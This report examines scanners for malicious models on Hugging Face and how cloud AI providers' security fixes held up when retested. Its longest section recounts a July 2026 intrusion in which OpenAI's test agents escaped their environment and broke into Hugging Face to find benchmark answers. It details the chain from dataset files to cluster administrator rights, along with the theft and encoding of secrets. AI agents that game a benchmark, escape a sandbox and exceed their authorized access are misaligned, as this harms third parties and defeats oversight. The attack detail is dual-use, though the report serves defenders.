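Hugging Face removes models after people report them. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a model that opened a reverse shell. It had been online for three days, with 108 downloads and no warning from the site's scanners, when Ali and Case detected it. Hugging Face took it down within two days of their report. The company also disabled a credential-stealing model that they reported.

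It is less certain whether Hugging Face would still run a flagged model on its own machines, as it did in 2024. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started from 16,977 models that Protect AI, one of Hugging Face's scanning partners, had flagged. They found references to these models in the code of more than 1,200 applications on Spaces. This suggests that flagged models can still run there, though a reference does not prove that the application loads the model.

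Warnings do not stop developers from using flagged models. About 22% of them appeared in at least one open-source project on GitHub, and researchers found no code that checked where a model came from or made it safe. Some developers may have had good reason to ignore the warnings, since many flags are false alarms.

### Scanners added since 2024

Since the Wiz research, Hugging Face has relied increasingly on outside companies to scan uploaded models. Protect AI's Guardian was the first addition. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* dates the partnership to October 2024 and reports four new detection modules since then. JFrog, which sells software-security tools, had joined by September 2025. That October, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear beside files.

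| Scanner | On Hugging Face since | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Before April 2024 | Functions that a pickle file imports |
| ClamAV | Before April 2024 | Known malware; later also code in model files |
| Protect AI Guardian | October 2024 | Attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats |
| JFrog | By September 2025 | Code that runs during loading, and whether it is harmful |
| VirusTotal | October 2025 | Models, datasets and related files |

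JFrog's extra step addresses a weakness of name lists. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, its scanner first identifies models that run code while loading, then analyses that code to decide whether it is malicious. JFrog claims that its technology reduced false positives by 96%, but this is the vendor's own figure and does not measure how many malicious models the scanner misses.

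Results from five scanners are not necessarily independent. For example, VirusTotal also uses ClamAV, so a file that ClamAV misses on Hugging Face will probably get past VirusTotal's ClamAV engine too.

### Missed models and false alarms

Attackers can avoid a denylist by calling a less familiar function that has the same effect. They can also package a file so that the scanner cannot open it but the model library can. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) reported that the company had uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face without detection.

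Ali and Case built ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs each model in isolation and records its system calls. For instance, a model that opens a credential file and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address matches a pattern for theft. The researchers ran the tool on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. They then tested four scanners that examine files without running them.

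| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 malicious models | False alarms on 252 harmless models, Ali and Case | False alarms on up to 959 harmless models, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 16 (6%) | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 16 (6%) | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 252 (100%) | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 91 (36%) | Not tested |

The detection rates should be read cautiously because ModelShield itself selected the 41 models. The researchers described only two as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. PickleScan's false-alarm rate also varied greatly with the sample. Qin and colleagues deliberately included harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, as well as many it had failed to scan.

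PickleScan did much better at detection in the test, catching every malicious file it could open. But it failed to open seven of the 92 malicious files. If those count as misses, it missed about 8%.

Hugging Face's own labels also produced false alarms. Qin and colleagues' survey of popular repositories included 8,859 scanned pickle files, of which 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 files labeled "unsafe" and found them harmless. The survey covered popular models, so it does not show how often the label is wrong for obscure new uploads, where an attack is more likely.

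Both research teams reduced false alarms by examining behaviour. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models, but it detected only 47 of 84 malicious ones. Most of the models it missed ran but did only something harmless, such as printing a message. Others needed software that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner, since a payload triggered by a particular date or input may do nothing during the test.

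Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, simulates the pickle instructions and uses a language model to assess whether the file's use of each function looks legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious files, with false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. However, it missed 24 of the malicious files when run with GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model.

### One million models, 100 of them malicious

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose a platform holds 1,000,000 models, 100 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious models and 9,999 harmless ones.

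| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged models is malicious. If 10,000 models are flagged and only one is malicious, reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes nearly 1,700 hours. Blocking them automatically avoids that work but shuts out 9,999 legitimate models. This may help explain why Hugging Face shows warnings instead, though the company's stated reason was that its users still depended on the pickle format.

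The assumed rate of 100 malicious models in a million is plausible. Ali and Case report that an earlier scanner, MalHug, identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 130 in a million. They also observed the same imbalance in a sample of 10,000 models, where the four file scanners together flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious.

Adding a second scanner with the same accuracy would reduce the expected number of missed models from five to 0.25, but only if the two scanners' errors were independent. In practice, scanners with similar lists tend to miss the same attacks. A second scanner would also nearly double the number of false alarms, to about 19,900.

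### Protecting downloaders and separating tenants

Scanning helps people who download models to their own computers. They load the file outside the platform's barriers, so a warning beforehand may be their only protection. A false alarm is usually a minor inconvenience if they can find another version of the model. Scanning is also fast. PickleScan took a median of 0.07 seconds per model in Ali and Case's test, and it still caught more than half of the malicious models they had found. However, models need to be scanned soon after upload. One malicious model already had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload.

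Wiz showed with a private upload that an attacker can target the platform without persuading anyone to download a model. If scanning is the only barrier between customers, one malicious file that the scanner misses can expose all of them.

PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are open source, so an attacker can test a file against them privately and change it until none of them flags it. A scanner that catches 95% of known attacks may therefore be much less likely to stop the next one. Even without this testing, an attacker who uploads 45 different files, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Scanning can reduce the number of attacks that reach the barriers between tenants, but it cannot replace those barriers.

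Safer weight formats still leave other ways to run code. Some models come with Python files that the library runs during loading, whatever the weight format. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines this risk. A provider that checks the weights also learns little about customers' custom containers and training jobs. Datasets can come with loading scripts too, and the intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset. A complete switch to safetensors in 2024 would have stopped Wiz's altered GPT-2 file, but not Wiz's attack through a Space's build instructions.

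## Whether the first fixes held when researchers tried again

All four providers had fixed the reported flaws by the time the research was published, but "fixed" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | What has changed | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Path closed | The reported attack no longer works | Someone repeats the attack and it fails |
| Weakness removed | The underlying mistake is gone everywhere in the service | The provider explains what it changed, and a search for other routes finds none |
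| Escape contained | Code that gets out of its container cannot reach other customers | Someone does get out, looks for other customers' data and finds none |

A provider can often block an attack path in a day or two, but limiting what an attacker can reach after escaping a customer's environment may require rebuilding the service. According to InfoQ (2026), after Wiz found a critical flaw in Cosmos DB, a cloud database that many customers share, Microsoft blocked the attack path within two days and then spent six months redesigning the system to address a credential that worked across customers.

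Published retests are a skewed sample, because researchers have little reason to write up an attack that failed. If an attack works on a retest, something was still wrong, but if nobody has published a retest of a provider, its fixes could be excellent or minimal.

### SAP's first fix lasted 12 days

By 28 February 2024 Wiz had got around SAP's fix of 16 February, using two vulnerabilities it had not reported before.

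Wiz's write-up describes five bugs but does not match them to these dates, so it is unclear what SAP fixed first. The February fix closed one attack path but did not remove the weakness. It may have blocked one way past the proxy, Wiz's main obstacle, and left others open.

SAP also replaced secrets in February, and it is normal to handle a serious report with a quick block followed by a slower, wider repair, so the first fix was not necessarily careless. The timeline does not show whether SAP regarded that fix as final.

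The fixes of 15 May covered everything Wiz had reported, which should include the proxy, the log server, the file shares and the deployment server. They probably removed the weakness in the places Wiz had looked, but nobody has published a later test of whether it remained elsewhere in AI Core.

In June 2026, the talk *Push-Pull-Pwn* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) presented a way to move between separated environments by planting altered images in a registry they share. Its case studies included SAP and Hugging Face. Wiz had already obtained write access to registries at both companies in 2024, so the talk may have drawn on that work and is not evidence of a new break-in.

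### Replicate's queue, reached a second time

Replicate's 24-hour fix encrypted its internal traffic and removed the privileges Wiz had used to forge packets. Ben-Sasson and Riancho later attacked Replicate again using the flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, which gave a container access to the node's disk. They put the exploit in a Cog package, as Wiz had done, and searched the node's files. They started with `/proc`, the folder where Linux shows details of running programs, and obtained the Redis password.

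With the password, which Wiz had lacked in January 2024, the encryption no longer mattered.

#### When the test took place

The slides don't date the test, but judging by other Wiz publications, it probably took place in or shortly before September 2024, about eight months after the first one. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch on 26 September. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, an earlier version of the talk, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) said the flaw was a "brand-new 0-day" (a flaw with no patch yet) when they used it on cloud providers. The test could have been somewhat later, because Wiz kept the technical details secret until 2025.

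#### Whether it was the same queue

The queue almost certainly had the same design as the central queue Wiz had found in January. One slide reads "Hello Redis my old friend", and the diagram matches the earlier queue. Replicate could have moved the queue to a new server in the meantime, but that would have made no difference to an attacker. The slides list the potential impact as accessing and interfering with prompts and predictions for both public and private models.

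Replicate's first fix probably closed the reported path, since nothing suggests that forging packets still worked. But the escape was not contained, because the password on one node still gave access to every tenant's requests.

In Replicate's defense, the new flaw was in NVIDIA's software, and if the test came before the patch, Replicate had no update to install. Replicate may also have caught the researchers. According to the abstract of the earlier talk, one of the intrusions alerted the security staff of a provider it doesn't name. A machine-written summary of Ben-Sasson and Riancho's talk names Replicate and describes the data exposure there as limited. The summary is weak evidence, but if it is right, it would explain why the words "Plot twist" follow the list of potential impacts in the Black Hat slides.

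#### What changed afterwards

Replicate does not appear to have published what it changed after the second escape. Updating the toolkit would have closed this path too, but would have left the queue just as exposed to another escape.

According to Wiz, NVIDIA's security team found that its September 2024 patch did not fully solve the problem. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed both the original flaw and a way around the patch. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also found the patch incomplete. A provider that updated promptly in September 2024 was therefore still vulnerable. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed NVIDIAScape, a second flaw in the same toolkit.

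According to its technical account, Wiz also tested the exploit for the original flaw inside a gVisor sandbox. The exploit could still mount the host's files, but using those files to take control of the host did not work unchanged on some versions of Linux. Wiz still calls gVisor a stronger alternative to ordinary containers.

### The same exploit at DigitalOcean and Azure

Ben-Sasson and Riancho also ran the exploit on DigitalOcean's Paperspace and Microsoft's Azure. These runs show how much the effects of an escape can vary even when the flaw is the same, but they did not test earlier repairs.

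At DigitalOcean, the researchers used Kubernetes credentials to list the cluster's machines and to get the registry secret of a container whose name suggests it was Riancho's own. As at SAP, they seem to have demonstrated the access on their own account and inferred that it extended to other customers, which is reasonable if the credentials applied to the whole cluster. Neither DigitalOcean nor the researchers have published details of the fix.

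The outcomes at the three providers ranged from minor impact to a complete takeover of the service. According to the machine-written summary, Azure had the mildest outcome, with no access to other customers, and DigitalOcean had the most severe. The abstract for *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), a talk at the Canadian security conference SecTor, attributes the differences to how each service was built and secured, not to the flaw. This is the best available evidence that a provider can limit the damage from an escape it could not have prevented.

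Azure's success did not last. The summary identifies the service as Azure Container Instances, whose customers Unit 42 had been able to reach in 2021. *Lost in Normalization*, a later talk at Black Hat Asia (2026), covers the GPU version of that service. Starting from one isolated container, the researchers found an exposed image containing the code of a sensitive internal component. Two new flaws in that code let them steal the credentials for other customers' private image registries. They also gained write access to a registry that supplied the service's own images, which could have let an attacker plant altered software across the platform. Microsoft retired the service shortly after the disclosure, but the abstract does not say whether the flaws were the reason.

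### Vertex AI and its service agents

In 2024 Unit 42 wrote that Google had eliminated "these specific issues" in Vertex AI, a statement that covers only the two attack paths it had reported. Both involved accounts that Google creates and manages so that its software can work with a customer's data. The main kind, called a service agent, often has broad permissions by default. Two teams have since found ways to misuse service agents in other parts of Vertex AI.

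#### A read-only user with root access

Ray on Vertex AI spreads a customer's computing work across a cluster of machines. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found in *Double Agent* that a user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to a command line with root privileges on the cluster's main machine. From there, the user could get a service agent's token from the metadata service and use it to read and write the customer's storage and database tables.

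The exposed identity was the Custom Code Service Agent, which Unit 42 had taken over through a training job in 2024. Google may have stopped training jobs from misusing it, but exposing it was still unsafe. However, the token could not perform operations on accounts and permissions, even though the service agent's role allowed some of them.

The team from the security company XM Cyber found a second route through Agent Engine, which hosts customers' AI agents. An employee allowed to update an agent could hide code in one of its tools. In the test, a currency converter opened a reverse shell when someone used it. The code could then take the token of another service agent, which had access to chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and the project's storage. The attacker needed no storage permissions, because Agent Engine would accept the altered code from a public storage bucket in any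 account.

Google replied that both services were "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. There is a case for that answer, since the attacker must already have an account in the customer's project, the customer decides who gets one, and neither attack reaches other customers. The case is much weaker for Ray, because few administrators would expect a role called "Viewer" to include root access.

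#### Agents that steal their own credentials

In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 obtained credentials for the same Agent Engine identity by deploying an agent that requested them from the metadata service. With these credentials, the researchers could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. They also downloaded restricted images from Google's private registries, as Unit 42 had in its earlier Vertex AI research.

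The token's settings, which customers could not edit, also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The agent would have needed further permissions to use those services, and it did not have them by default. Unit 42 considered this barrier effective but still objected to the broad settings.

Google did more in response to this report. It changed the process for deploying agents, so Unit 42's code may no longer work, and documented which accounts Vertex AI uses. It also advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own account, limited to the permissions the deployed agent needs. This can remove the weakness, but only for customers who make the change.

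Unit 42 also asked whether an attacker could alter the images Google uses to run the service, since doing so might have affected other customers. Google said its controls prevented the service agent from altering the images and that nobody could override those controls. Unit 42 accepted on this basis that the design blocks such an attack, but it did not report testing the controls.

#### A flaw that did cross between customers

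On 20 February 2026 Google Cloud disclosed a separate flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, which customers use to track and compare training runs. The software stored data in buckets with predictable names, so an attacker could work out a name and create the bucket before the victim did. Because bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, the victim's software might then use the attacker's bucket as its own.

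Google rated the flaw "High" because someone without a login could use it to run code in another customer's environment, or to steal or tamper with models. The company had already applied mitigations and told customers they did not need to do anything. The flaw had nothing to do with the permissions Unit 42 reported in 2024, so it was not a failed repair. But it means that Vertex AI's tenant separation was not proven sound just because the 2024 research found no access between customers.

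### How each provider's fixes compare

The providers deserve credit for their speed and cooperation. Wiz wrote that it had rarely encountered professionalism like Replicate's, and it thanked SAP for its cooperation. None of the accounts describes a provider inviting the researchers back, but this is good practice because the people who found a flaw know best where a repair is likely to be weak. SAP's customers were better off because Wiz tested the February patch before anyone published the attack.

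Hugging Face's row includes the July 2026 intrusion, which was an attack rather than a research test.

| Provider and date of fix | Change announced | Meaning of "fixed" it meets | Retest known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP AI Core, February 2024 | First flaw fixed, secrets replaced | Path closed, at most | Wiz, by 28 February 2024 | Bypassed with two new flaws |
| SAP AI Core, May 2024 | All reported flaws fixed | Path closed; weakness probably removed where Wiz had looked | None | Unknown |
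| Replicate, January 2024 | Internal traffic encrypted, network privileges removed | Path closed | Wiz, probably around September 2024 | Queue reached again by another route |
| Replicate, after the second escape | Fix developed with Wiz, no details | Path closed, presumably | None | Unknown |
| DigitalOcean Paperspace, after the toolkit test | Fix developed with Wiz, no details | Path closed, presumably | None | Unknown |
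| Google Vertex AI, by November 2024 | Two specific issues fixed | Path closed | Related features only: XM Cyber and Unit 42, published in 2026 | Broad service agents exposed again, inside the customer's own project |
| Hugging Face, by April 2024 | All issues resolved, areas running models segmented | Path closed, by its own account | No research test; intrusion in July 2026 | Intruder reached several clusters |

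## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and had made the models less likely to refuse such work. The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to the benchmark, and broke in to look for them.

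The intrusion began with the kind of upload that ordinary users make every day, much as the 2024 research attacks had. It ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents' network access.

The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is strong. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

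Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical timeline of the campaign, reconstructed from logs. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), dates the first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 recorded actions. The agents spent only about two and a half of those four and a half days inside Hugging Face, and most of what they tried did not get them any further. The security news site breached.company reports that about 700 agents took part.

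### From a dataset to a worker

Hugging Face's dataset server opens uploaded datasets so visitors can see the first rows or search the contents. Programs called workers do this in pods on the company's production Kubernetes infrastructure. Like a model server, a worker has to process files that strangers wrote.

On 10 July, one of the agents found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and passed the credentials to other agents. The agents could probably have done as much with an account of their own.

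According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the agents made an early, failed attempt by submitting a dataset that directed the worker to the cloud metadata service's address. The dataset loader checks such addresses against an allowlist, and it refused this one because the address did not belong to Hugging Face.

However, the allowlist covered only network addresses. HDF5, a file format for scientific data, allows a dataset to keep its raw numbers in a separate file. The agents' next dataset named files on the worker, and the worker opened them and returned their contents as if they were rows of data. No code ran, but the files included the worker's settings, which contained passwords and tokens.

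A second flaw let the agents run code. One field in a dataset's configuration should have held a number, but the loader also accepted a template, which is text containing expressions for a program to evaluate. The loader evaluated the agents' expressions without a sandbox. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

The agents controlled those workers partly through Hugging Face itself. The workers fetched instructions from a public dataset and uploaded the results to it. Limits on outgoing connections would have had to allow this traffic, because dataset workers have legitimate reasons to contact Hugging Face. The agents also used public websites that store text or relay requests, and switched channels when one stopped working. Strict limits on outgoing connections could have blocked those other channels.

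### From a worker to the node

The metadata service was the first internal boundary to fail. Pods could reach it, so the agents obtained the identity of the node the worker ran on and could authenticate to Kubernetes as that node.

OpenAI describes one agent that could use the node's identity to read information about the node and the worker's pod, but was refused when it asked for wider lists or the cluster's secrets. Other agents got around those limits by requesting tokens for a storage driver, the program that connects disks to pods. A node may request tokens on behalf of programs that run on it, so Kubernetes issued them through its normal procedure. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, according to trackr.live.

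The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, which Hatagale argues it should never have had. No rule blocked privileged pods either, which run with few of the usual restrictions and can take control of their node. The agents created one with the node's whole file system attached, gained root on the node and spread to 11 nodes. They set up their pods to replace one another, so deleting pods would not have removed the agents.

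Refusing privileged pods is an ordinary precaution. SAP AI Core already checked new pods automatically in 2024, though imperfectly. A similar check at Hugging Face would at least have forced the agents to find another way to get root access.

The code that gained root ran in a pod that the agents had created, and none of the accounts of these steps mentions a flaw in the host kernel. A gVisor sandbox around the dataset worker would therefore have done little by itself to stop the agents from gaining root.

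### From one cluster to several

The agents could now read Kubernetes secrets, one of which held 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to a secret as a whole, so anyone allowed to read one of these keys could read them all. The keys included one for the company's private network and a credential for its access broker, a service through which staff and software connect to many clusters.

Hugging Face had divided its infrastructure into several clusters, but the broker used the same credential for more than one of them. That credential also belonged by mistake to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted access. According to Hatagale's account, which is based on Hugging Face's timeline, the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

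OpenAI gives a slightly different count, reporting administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. It also reports that the broker's credential revealed about 54 Kubernetes destinations. breached.company concludes that the stolen credential gave administrator rights "everywhere". The documented access covers far fewer clusters, though the agents may not have tried the rest.

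The shared credential removed the protection that separate clusters gave Azure's customers in 2021, when a stolen token worked in only one cluster.

breached.company and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a consultancy's summary, give times for the main steps. All of them fall on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day of the campaign, with 7,677 recorded actions.

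| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 04:38 | A dataset makes a worker return its own files |
| About 16:07 | The agents run their first command on a worker |
| 19:53 | A privileged pod gives them root on a node |
| 21:23 | The node joins the company's private network |
| 22:43 | The broker's credential gives them administrator rights on other clusters |

By these times, the agents were administering clusters less than seven hours after their first command. The usual figure, which OpenAI's report also gives, is just under 13 hours, probably because it counts until the early hours of 12 July, when the agents created pods in more clusters.

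The intruders used two other stolen keys to get into systems outside Kubernetes. With the private network key, they enrolled machines in Hugging Face's network 181 times and got past the network rules protecting its source code. They downloaded four private code repositories. They used the other key, which signs Hugging Face's identity tokens, to forge a token and download a private 731 MB file from a user's account.

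### What held

#### Cloud permissions

The agents held credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, but according to Hatagale, the cloud provider's permission system blocked every real attempt to change anything there. The agents sent their destructive requests only as dry runs, which check whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. This restraint makes it harder to tell how much damage the permissions prevented.

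#### The main database

The agents' attempts to connect to the main database behind Hugging Face's website timed out, even after they had administrator rights on clusters, because network rules accepted connections only from approved sources. They could read the dataset server's separate database. According to noze, they did not write to it, and network traffic records rule out bulk copying.

In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents took test solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database", which readers could easily take to mean the main database. Later, more precise accounts support the narrower reading.

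#### The build pipeline

The agents had permission to change a small number of internal code repositories. They altered one, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered an automated build, which contacted an outside address to show that it had run. According to trackr.live, a rule on what the build system may execute blocked malicious changes to the build scripts. Hugging Face closed the request without merging it. Its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints, according to noze.

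The build pipeline kept altered software from reaching customers, but only after running something for the agents. A more patient intruder might have used that run to look for credentials inside the build system, which the agents were also trying to reach.

Systems outside the workers enforced the barriers around the cloud accounts and the main database, so root access on a node did not let the agents switch them off. The address allowlist, by contrast, was part of the worker's own software. It blocked one kind of request, and the agents got past it by requesting a local file.

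### What the agents took

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, an older benchmark. The only other customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.

OpenAI lists more stolen data than Hugging Face does, though both may be describing the same datasets. One agent took a private 16 MB CyberGym archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. Another copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset. OpenAI does not say whether those rows came from the five datasets in Hugging Face's count.

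Even on the shorter list, the intrusion broke tenant separation. It started with a dataset uploaded through a user's account and ended with access to other customers' private data. Most of the 2024 research gave less direct evidence of such access.

The theft was small mainly because the agents were looking for benchmark solutions. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of the recorded actions, about 0.3%, sent data out. An intruder looking for valuable private models would have had the same administrator rights and signing key, and could probably have taken much more, though how much more is uncertain. trackr.live points out that the forged tokens worked on the services where the agents tried them, which does not prove that every Hugging Face service would have accepted them. The main database was also out of reach.

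The count of about 17,600 actions is a minimum because it covers only what Hugging Face could recover. Much of the record came from the agents' own logs in the Modal customer's container, which the agents had used as a base. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Hugging Face had asked for the agents' full records and that OpenAI had not agreed. OpenAI's August report added details such as the number of workers affected, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face received the full records.

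Later updates have changed this account little. In September 2026, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. In late November, Hugging Face's original announcement still described its check for affected customer data as unfinished, although the July timeline had already given the result.

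### Whether the 2024 repair covered the dataset workers

In 2024 Wiz had taken over a node's identity in the same way, from a pod that ran customers' models, and had recommended closing that path. Two years later a pod that processed datasets could still reach the service. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked pods across the whole cluster from reaching it only after the July intrusion.

The simplest explanation is that Hugging Face fixed the inference service, where Wiz had found the problem, and left the dataset workers unchanged. The company's 2024 statement fits this explanation because it described separating and securing the areas where models run, and dataset workers do not run models. Staff may have thought of these workers as internal tools that only read files, although those files came from the public.

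Hugging Face may instead have closed the path everywhere in 2024 and then built new clusters with the cloud provider's defaults, which on Amazon can leave the service open to pods. Or it may have chosen to leave the service reachable and limit what a node's identity could do. Kubernetes denied one agent's requests for the kind of lists and secrets that Wiz had obtained with a node's identity in 2024, which gives this second explanation some support. But the two cases probably involved different clusters, and the dataset cluster may always have had tighter permissions.

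The weakness that Wiz reported was still present in Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, but accounts of the intrusion do not establish whether pods in the inference service could still reach the metadata service. Hugging Face has never said publicly which settings it changed in 2024 or on which clusters. The 2024 repair may have held where Hugging Face applied it, in which case the company failed to look for the same weakness elsewhere. Otherwise, Hugging Face had left open or reopened the path that Wiz reported.

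### The repairs

Hugging Face's announcement lists most of the repairs, and noze also reports the block on the metadata service. The announcement does not list repairs for some of the weaknesses that let the agents move between systems.

| Weakness | Repair listed |
|---|---|
| Dataset loader returned local files and ran code | Both paths closed |
| Pods could reach the metadata service | Blocked for pods across the cluster |
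| No rule refused privileged pods | Stricter rules on new pods |
| Storage driver could create pods anywhere | None specific to the driver |
| 136 keys in one secret | Affected keys replaced; no mention of dividing them |
| One broker credential for several clusters | Affected credentials replaced; no mention of one per cluster |
| Alert did not reach staff on call | Serious alerts now page someone within minutes |

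Hugging Face may have fixed the driver and the broker without listing the changes, since "additional guardrails" could include both. The broker matters most, because if a new credential also opens several clusters, anyone who stole it would have the same access.

The company also had to rebuild the affected nodes, because the agents' pods could replace one another. Replacing the stolen credentials was harder, because the agents had encoded much of the data they sent out. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered by decoding the traffic. If the company had replaced only the secrets from the first search, the other three quarters would have kept working. As a precaution, it also began replacing secrets that it did not know to be stolen, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their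 accounts.

Hugging Face's monitoring software detected the attack and connected the separate warning signs, but it rated the result too low to page anyone, and the busiest part of the intrusion fell on a weekend. The agents went from their first command to administrator rights on other clusters in under seven hours. A prompt page on that Saturday afternoon could have given staff time to disconnect the workers before the agents reached the broker's credential. The company says a serious alert now reaches a member of staff in minutes on any day of the week.

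## What providers disclosed, and whether attackers used the flaws

Hugging Face published enough about the July 2026 intrusion for outsiders to retrace most of it. Much less information is public about the 2024 flaws, and a large part of it comes from the researchers who found them.

### What a customer needs to know

Customers of a shared platform can't inspect the provider's machines, so they depend on the provider's disclosure to judge whether a flaw put their data at risk. A useful disclosure covers six points:

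- the cause of the flaw;
- the services it affected;
- the period of exposure, from the day the flaw appeared to the day of the repair;
- what the provider changed;
- which logs the provider examined, and for which dates;
- a public identifier, usually a CVE number, so that people can tell when two statements concern the same flaw.

Customers can use these details because they have evidence that the provider lacks. Suppose someone stole an Amazon key that a company had stored in SAP AI Core. Any record of the thief using the key would be in the company's own Amazon account, where SAP cannot see it. The company could search that account for requests from unfamiliar addresses, but only if it knew that the flaw had exposed the key, and roughly when.

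### Who published what

The table shows who made each point public. "Researchers" means that the provider itself is not known to have published it.

| Disclosure | Cause | Affected services | Period of exposure | Repair | Logs examined | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, April 2024 | Provider, in part; researchers in full | Researchers | Nobody | Provider, in outline | Nobody | None known |
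| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Nobody | Provider | Nobody | Provider | Nobody | None known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Provider | Provider | Provider, for the intrusion only | Provider | Provider | None known |
| Replicate, 2024 | Provider | Provider | Nobody | Provider | Nobody | None known |
| SAP, July 2024 | Researchers | Researchers | Nobody | Researchers, dates only | Nobody | None known |
| Google, November 2024 | Researchers | Researchers | Nobody | Researchers, no details | Nobody | None known |

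The missing CVE numbers matter least, because they are mainly useful for software that customers install themselves. The missing exposure dates are more serious, because the date of a researcher's report gives only a minimum exposure time, which for SAP is 111 days. The flaws could have existed for years before the report.

SAP thanked Wiz on its website but left the researchers to explain the flaws. SAP's view that the logs from its own services were not sensitive became public only through Wiz's write-up. Google's customers also learned of the 2024 fixes from Unit 42.

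In April 2024, Hugging Face attributed Wiz's findings to pickle and to shortcomings in its sandboxes. This explanation covers how Wiz took over a node through an uploaded model, but it omits a second attack that did not involve pickle, in which Wiz could overwrite customers' images through the build step for Spaces. Customers who read only Hugging Face's statement could have concluded that avoiding pickle models was enough to protect them.

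Hugging Face's account of July 2026 is by far the fullest of the six, although The Stack called its first notice "detail-thin". That notice described both of the agents' ways in as code-execution paths, but according to the timeline published 11 days later, one of them returned local files. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that Hugging Face then quietly edited the timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. Such corrections are normal in the weeks after an intrusion, and a short early notice followed by a long report serves customers better than silence until everything is certain.

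Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure of five datasets covers only the customer content that Hugging Face identified. The agents also reached credentials, clusters and source code.

### Delays before publication

Replicate's customers heard about its flaw in May 2024, roughly four months after the repair, and SAP's customers heard nine weeks after SAP's repair. Without repair dates, the delays for Google and for Hugging Face's first disclosure are unknown. Hugging Face disclosed actual intrusions much faster, announcing the Spaces incident the week it was detected and the 2026 intrusion three days after cutting off the agents.

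The difference is partly reasonable, because customers may have to replace their keys at once after an intrusion. When researchers report a flaw privately, they are the only people known to have used it, and publishing early could lead others to exploit it.

But customers' logs expire in the meantime. A Replicate customer that kept logs for 90 days would have had none from before the repair by the time Wiz published. An SAP customer with the same retention period would have had 27 days of logs from the period of exposure.

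### Commercial ties

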